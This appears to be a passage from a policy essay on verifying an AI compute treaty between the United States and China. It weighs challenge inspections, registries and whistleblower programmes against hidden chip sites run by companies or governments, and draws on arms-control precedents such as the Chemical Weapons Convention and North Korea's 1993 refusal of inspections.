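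The treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which could be enough to start an investigation. Suppose satellite analysts have a list of 58 suspected sites, eight of which belong to an undeclared run. If inspectors visited 20 at random, they would have about a 97% chance of reaching at least one of the eight, but would reach only about three on average. They would need documents or witnesses from those three to find the others.

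Rahman's advice to coordinate inspections also applies here, since a visit to one site warns whoever runs the rest. Ten visits would use half of a country's annual allowance, so a sensible treaty might count a coordinated operation as one inspection.

Arms control offers imperfect precedents. The US-Russian nuclear inspections that Rahman cites, from 2011 to 2022, show that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at short notice, but those inspections took place at declared facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because it gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No state appears to have used that right, so there is little evidence of how well such inspections would work in a dispute between major powers.

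### When a government runs the hidden sites

Together, these tools work much better against companies than against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states. He rates a registry with location checks as high against companies and medium against states, and inspections and the memory limit as medium against both. He thinks none of these tools would defeat a determined state on its own.

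A government can pay for sites from a classified budget, choose staff it trusts and imprison those who talk. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret programmes will have bought most of their chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is good for Nvidia chips but weaker for a country that makes its own, because the government under suspicion would hold the production records. Foreign inspectors would have to be inside the factories before the chips left.

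A medium rating for inspections seems too high under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose. Every challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. To make up for this, the draft treaty lets both countries run their own verification and gives them everything its technical body learns, so an American or Chinese intelligence agency could combine a gap in the register with information from its own sources.

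A state can still refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of sites in North Korea after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could draw conclusions from the refusal, but the inspectors never saw the sites.
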